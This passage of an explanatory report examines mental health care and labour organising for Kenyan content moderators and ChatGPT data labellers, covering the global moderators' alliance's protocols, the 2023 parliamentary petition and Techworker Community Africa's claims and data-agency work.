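The alliance wants counselling and other support to continue for at least 24 months after a contract ends, because symptoms can appear late. Psychiatrists recognise a delayed form of PTSD in which a person does not meet the full criteria until at least six months after the trauma. Former moderators also told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the effects got worse after they left and had to face ordinary life without the coping methods they had developed at work. The higher distress among former moderators in the survey is consistent with this, but does not prove that leaving made anyone worse. When care comes through an employer, a worker on a short contract can lose counselling and income at once when it ends.

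The published demands differ most on how long care should last:

| Who made the demand | Who should give the care | When workers could use it | After the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCA and Okinyi | Professional psychiatrists | Not specified | Not specified |
| Kenyan and German data workers (SUPERRR Lab) | Independent, registered clinicians | 24 hours a day | On request, with no end date |
| Global alliance (UNI Global Union) | Licensed therapists independent of the employer | 24 hours a day, with at least 45 minutes of individual counselling a month | At least 24 months |
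| Abdelkadir and colleagues | External clinicians, for assessments | Regular assessments, for example every quarter | 6 to 12 months |

UNI does not explain why it chose 24 months. Abdelkadir and colleagues based their shorter period on what moderators asked for, though their survey found no measurable fall in distress over time. Neither figure can be taken as the time people need to recover.

The alliance's rule calls for care for 24 months after a worker's contract ends. A ChatGPT labeller who lost their job when the project closed in March 2022 would have had care until March 2024. A 12-month rule would have ended it in March 2023, two months before Okinyi and Mathenge described their team's trauma in public. Okinyi stayed at Sama after the project closed, until the end of 2022. He would have relied on Sama's ordinary programme while employed, and then had care under the alliance's rule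 until the end of 2024. Both 24-month periods were over by the time the alliance published its protocols in June 2025, so adopting them now would help the ChatGPT team only if companies applied them to past workers.

The rule could also fail in practice. UNI does not specify whether the 24 months restart with each short contract, or who pays if the outsourcing firm closes. Care can also be hard to reach from abroad. Pauline, a pseudonymous Facebook moderator who had returned to South Africa, had only a Kenyan number to call and could not afford the international rate. Abdelkadir and colleagues suggest extending workers' health insurance, which could pay for a therapist near home and would not depend on the firm keeping its client.

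### Who should provide and pay for care

UNI argues that technology companies are ultimately responsible, because they control the training, review policies, software and performance measures even when a contractor employs the workers. Malgwi wants Meta and other platforms to pay for a mental health programme covering moderators, annotators and labellers. The Kenyan and German data workers want contracts directly with the client, to end what they call "the blame game". Ngugi reported in November 2026 that the Oversight Lab similarly complains that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue a contractor while another company benefits from their work.

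OpenAI held Sama responsible for the labellers' care, while Meta told Context that it audits its contractors to check that they provide the required on-site support. An auditor can easily confirm that a firm employs a therapist, but it is harder to find out whether workers trust that therapist. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, said that when a client's representative visited, the project manager followed him even to the toilet so that nobody could speak to him. Abdelkadir and colleagues recommend that platforms' contracts require anonymous quarterly surveys of moderators' well-being, which would let moderators report problems without having to speak to a representative in person.

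Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm that works for TikTok and Meta, told TIME that it believed it already complied with all eight protocols. It told Context that distressing material made up less than 5 per cent of what its moderators reviewed. If that material also took up less than 5 per cent of their time, they would spend under two hours of a 40-hour week on it, well within the alliance's cap. But the figure is an average, and a moderator assigned to the worst queue could see far more.

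Workers dispute Telus's record on other protocols. Berfin Şirin Tunç, who moderates TikTok for Telus in Turkey, told TIME that she earned little more than $4 an hour and that all her colleagues were in debt. Fifteen workers there are suing Telus, saying it dismissed them after they organised a union. Telus says it respects the right to organise and that Turkey's labour ministry found the dismissals were based on performance.

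No company appears to have formally adopted the eight protocols by December 2026. The closest thing to an adoption came before the protocols, when UNI Europa's *Teleperformance and UNI Global Union sign global agreement* (2022) announced commitments on health and safety and content moderation for the outsourcing firm's 440,000 employees. That agreement at least gives unions a way to negotiate over counselling with a large employer of moderators.

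In October 2026, two members of Abdelkadir's research team wrote in Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* that moderators still lacked government policies requiring companies to support their mental well-being. That June, members of the International Labour Organization had adopted a convention that Human Rights Watch welcomed in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention sets standards on matters including safety and health, but it binds only countries that ratify it. Because it concerns people who work through digital labour platforms, it may do more for Kenyans who label data as freelancers than for employees of an outsourcing firm, as the ChatGPT labellers were.

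## How the workers and TCA have campaigned, and with what result

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to register the Content Moderators Union. The established Communication Workers Union of Kenya (COWU) supported them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Moderators working for any major technology company could join.

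Sama's staff had made an earlier attempt to organise in 2019, when Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts there, started a group to negotiate over pay and mental health care. Workers told Citizen Digital that Facebook and Sama ignored the group's demands, broke it up and forced Motaung to leave Kenya. Sama later lost the Facebook work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. In their lawsuit, Facebook moderators alleged that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, avoided hiring Sama's former staff, and that the change of contractor was meant to punish people for organising.

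By September 2024 the new union had more than 400 members at several companies, but TIME reported that Okinyi, its chairperson, was still trying to get it registered. An unregistered union has little power to make an employer negotiate. Six months later Fairwork, an Oxford research project that rates working conditions, still described data workers who stood up to their employers as fighting alone, because they had no collective bargaining unit. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) adds that some firms dismiss such workers, one by one or all together.

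### The petition of July 2023

Two months after the vote, Mathenge, Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Kelvin Mulinya petitioned the National Assembly, the lower house of Kenya's parliament. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, also represents moderators in court. Truthout's *Kenyan workers who trained ChatGPT demand govt investigate work conditions*, which calls her Mercy Sumbi, quotes her asking parliament to "urgently regulate tech work". The non-profit Foxglove backed the petition and the union.

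The petitioners described their illnesses and the lack of care, but they mainly objected to outsourcing. They argued that American companies use it to "export harmful and dangerous work to Kenyan youth", who get neither the pay nor the protection of the companies' own employees.

They asked MPs to investigate Sama and the other firms in Kenya that moderate content or do AI work for companies such as Meta, TikTok, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also asked MPs to examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected the workers, and called for firms that had contributed to the exploitation of young Kenyans to lose their licences.

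The petitioners also asked Parliament to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, extend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers, and amend occupational health law to make exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard. The change to health law might have done the most for workers' mental health, because a safety inspector could then have asked Sama how it limited the harmful content labellers read. The law would have covered both moderators and labellers, whoever the client was.

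None of the requests that Citizen Digital reported would have given the four petitioners treatment or compensation. The Facebook moderators were seeking compensation through the courts.

OpenAI's spokesperson told ITWeb Africa that the annotators' efforts had been "immensely valuable", but did not say what the company's "ethical and wellness standards" required or whether Sama had met them. ITWeb Africa noted that OpenAI offered no solution. If OpenAI already had these standards during the project, it could have checked Sama's counselling against them.

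### What became of the petition

Ten months later, MPs did not seem to have responded to the petition. *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (Wangari, 2024), an article in Kenya's Standard newspaper, described the petition but reported no hearing or decision. Mathenge told Wangari that he welcomed investors who brought jobs, as long as the working conditions were right.

The petition is also missing from the National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), which lists 118 petitions that MPs or the Speaker presented to the House between November 2022 and 20 August 2026. The list includes two petitions that MPs withdrew and one on food security that has been under consideration since March 2023, so a petition that had stalled in committee should appear too. Most likely, nobody ever presented the moderators' petition to the House.

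The numbering is consistent with this. Petitions 36, 40, 41 and 43 of 2023 reached the House between late June and mid-August, but 37, 38, 39 and 42 are not on the list. The moderators' petition may have received one of those numbers and gone no further, but this is only a guess, because the list has many other unexplained gaps. Nothing on the list shows that parliament rejected the petition, and no committee appears to have published a report on it.

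MPs dealt with other petitions about technology companies. On 15 August 2023, about five weeks after the moderators' petition, the Speaker presented one that asked parliament to ban TikTok. The committee took thirteen months to report, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that the committee had rejected a ban and proposed closer regulation of social media platforms instead. Parliament moved much faster on a petition to give legal recognition and protection to motorcycle riders who work through apps. The Speaker presented it in September 2024, and the House adopted the committee's report the following April. Since parliament has handled a petition from people who work for technology companies, the subject of the moderators' petition alone is unlikely to have stopped it.

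### Kenyan law since the petition

In May 2024 Musa Nyandusi, the Labour Ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, told Wangari that the government had recognised "some loopholes" in its safety policy. He said employers were responsible for providing a safe workplace, but Wangari reported no plan to name harmful content as a hazard.

The government then took up the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which workers feared would weaken their position. In September 2025, 35 tech workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, were challenging it in court. They said President William Ruto had announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also argued that the Senate had favoured technology companies and held no public participation sessions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge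 bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* reported that the workers wanted an urgent order to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. It also cited the majority leader as confirming that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed.

Kenya does not appear to have changed its health law as the petitioners wanted, but workers have had more success in court. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya, although Meta argued that it had no base there and did not trade there. Moderators could therefore bring claims against the client, Meta, as well as the outsourcing firm, which is part of what the petitioners wanted parliament to guarantee.

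### The launch of the global alliance

On 30 April 2025, moderators from nine countries met in Nairobi to launch the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. The alliance planned to coordinate campaigns, study health and safety, and negotiate with technology companies and their contractors, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025). An international alliance makes sense because a union in one country has little power over a client that can move its work to another.

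COWU's general secretary, Benson Okwaro, spoke for Kenyan workers at the launch. He welcomed investment in content moderation, provided it did not damage workers' health.

### What TCA has done since 2024

Techworker Community Africa (TCA) joined a campaign that already had a union, lawyers and foreign supporters. Okinyi told TIME, "The biggest problem is that workers are not informed of their rights", and said TCA was trying to train them. Training could help workers and students spot vague contracts, like those the ChatGPT labellers complained about, before they sign them. TCA has not said how many people it has trained.

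Fairwork provides some outside evidence that TCA is active. In March 2025 Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian who moderated TikTok for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, died in Kenya. Fairwork cited press reports that she had asked for the ticket home that her contract promised, and that her superiors laughed and refused. She had no work permit, which would have made it hard to leave the country. Fairwork did not give a cause of death. It said that activists came together afterwards from groups including TCA, the union, the Data Labelers Association and the Kenyan organisation Siasa Place.

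TCA's founders have also worked with academics. Okinyi and Mathenge co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), and both give TCA as an affiliation, but the study's official partners were the union and the Swiss NGO PersonalData.IO. From August 2024 to March 2025, the union's leaders met the researchers online every week, helped write a questionnaire and sent it to workers they knew. They also helped map 17 outsourcing firms, which the study says operate in 43 African countries.

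Of the 63 workers who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress, 52 a fear of reprisals for speaking up and 47 a lack of psychological support. The fear of reprisals may explain why former employees lead so much of the campaign. Former employees also made up most of the sample. Of the 81 participants, 67 were unemployed, and only three had worked exclusively as data labellers. Pidoux and colleagues present the survey as exploratory and do not claim it represents the whole workforce.

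The map lists the company Africashore as having 3,047,956 employees, more than Walmart has. That figure must be wrong, so the map is a better guide to where firms operate than to how many people they employ.

Okinyi and Mathenge have reached a wider audience by appearing in *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch. Sundance Collab offers a free recording of their discussion with Veatch and two other participants. Okinyi and Mathenge also co-wrote, with Anwar and others, *Africa's data workers are being exploited by foreign tech firms*, an article that lists TCA among the groups helping data workers. The article publicises TCA but does not independently confirm its work, because two of TCA's founders helped write it.

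The psychological support is the hardest part of TCA's work to confirm, because TCA does not say who provides it or how a worker can get it. An account based on a conversation with Okinyi and another founder, Kings Korodi, describes TCA's three main activities as workers' rights advocacy, skills training and civic education, and does not list psychological support among them. TCA may offer this support informally, or may not have had the money to start.

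### Who deserves the credit

That account, Strong Brand Social's *The Resistance to Big Tech AI is Coming from Nairobi*, also contains the fullest list of TCA's achievements. Strong Brand Social is a marketing business that gives TCA 1 per cent of the sales of one of its workshops and encourages readers to donate. It has an interest in making TCA look effective, and other sources often credit different people or organisations:

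| Achievement credited to TCA | What other sources report |
|---|---|
| Petitioning parliament about big technology companies | Four former labellers filed the petition in July 2023, and TIME dates TCA to 2024 |
| Taking Meta to court in Nairobi | Sama's former Facebook moderators brought the case, with Foxglove's support |
| Helping to establish the global alliance | UNI Global Union names COWU as the Kenyan union involved and does not mention TCA |
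| Petitioning against changes to platform labour law | 35 tech workers went to court over a bill, with support from The Oversight Lab |

Strong Brand Social says that Okinyi and Korodi petitioned parliament together, but Citizen Digital does not name Korodi among the four petitioners. He may have helped with the petition without signing it. Korodi worked on the ChatGPT project, and he told Wangari that he had dreamed about what he read there and had bought whatever antidepressants he could afford.

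TCA's founders may think of everything they have done since 2023 as TCA's work, which would help explain the claims. Okinyi chaired the union and worked with COWU and UNI, so he may well have helped set up the alliance, but he would have done so as a union leader. Strong Brand Social itself says only that TCA "stood alongside" the workers suing Meta, some of whom are members.

Strong Brand Social appears to be the only source for two other claims. It says TCA contributed to discussions on platform work at the International Labour Organization in Geneva. This is plausible, because the organisation was negotiating its convention, but worker groups can take part in such talks without having much influence on the text. It also says TCA pushed firms such as Sama to introduce a cost-of-living allowance, which, if true, would be TCA's most concrete gain for workers. Sama's payslips could show when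 the allowance began and how much it was worth, but not whether TCA's pressure was the reason.

### TCA as a data agency

TCA also sells the kind of work its founders once did for Sama. The argument is that clients can deal directly with workers and avoid paying an outsourcing firm. Strong Brand Social says that a rate of $15 an hour can shrink to less than $1 by the time it reaches the worker, and that what TCA's clients pay goes "straight to the people doing the work". The gap was smaller on the ChatGPT project, where the rate paid was six to nine times what the labellers received.

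TCA could not pass on to its workers everything its clients pay. It has to cover project managers and quality checks, and counselling would add to its costs. But it could still pay much better than Sama did. If TCA charged Sama's rate of $12.50 an hour and spent half on overheads, labellers would earn $6.25 an hour, more than four times the $1.44 that Sama's agents took home if they met every target. TCA does not publish its rates, so it's impossible to tell what its workers actually earn.

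The agency's size is also uncertain, since CERECK's interview with Okinyi puts TCA at both more than 400 people and more than 4,000. Strong Brand Social describes the 4,000 as workers in TCA's "direct network" and says firms have blacklisted many of them for speaking up. A network can include anyone who has attended a training session or joined a messaging group, so it may be ten times the size of the active membership and is a poor measure of how many people could start work for a client. TCA says it distributes donations to the collective, but a gift of $4,000 shared equally among 4,000 people would give each person only a dollar.

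Techworker Community Africa sells services that include reviewing hate speech, violence and explicit material. In its FAQs, it warns that this work can cause anxiety, depression and PTSD, and that moderators often lack adequate breaks and mental health care. It promises clients a project plan with timelines, milestones and resource allocation, but it does not list any safeguards for the people it would assign to them, such as limits on exposure, a right to refuse a task or counselling after a project ends.

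TCA may have such rules without publishing them, or it may not yet have sold any moderation of this kind. It has good reason to set rules before it does, because a small agency that promises to work "quickly and affordably" will face the same pressure as Sama to keep its prices down, and therapists and shorter shifts are expensive. TCA could adopt the global alliance's protocols and include their cost in its quotes, so that clients know what they are paying for and workers know what to expect.

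Workers would also need somewhere to complain. TCA's founders know what this job is like, which should make them better employers than most. But Okinyi runs TCA and has chaired the union, and Mathenge, another TCA founder, is administrator of the union's steering committee. A moderator who fell ill on a TCA project and asked the union for help could find the same people on both sides of the dispute.
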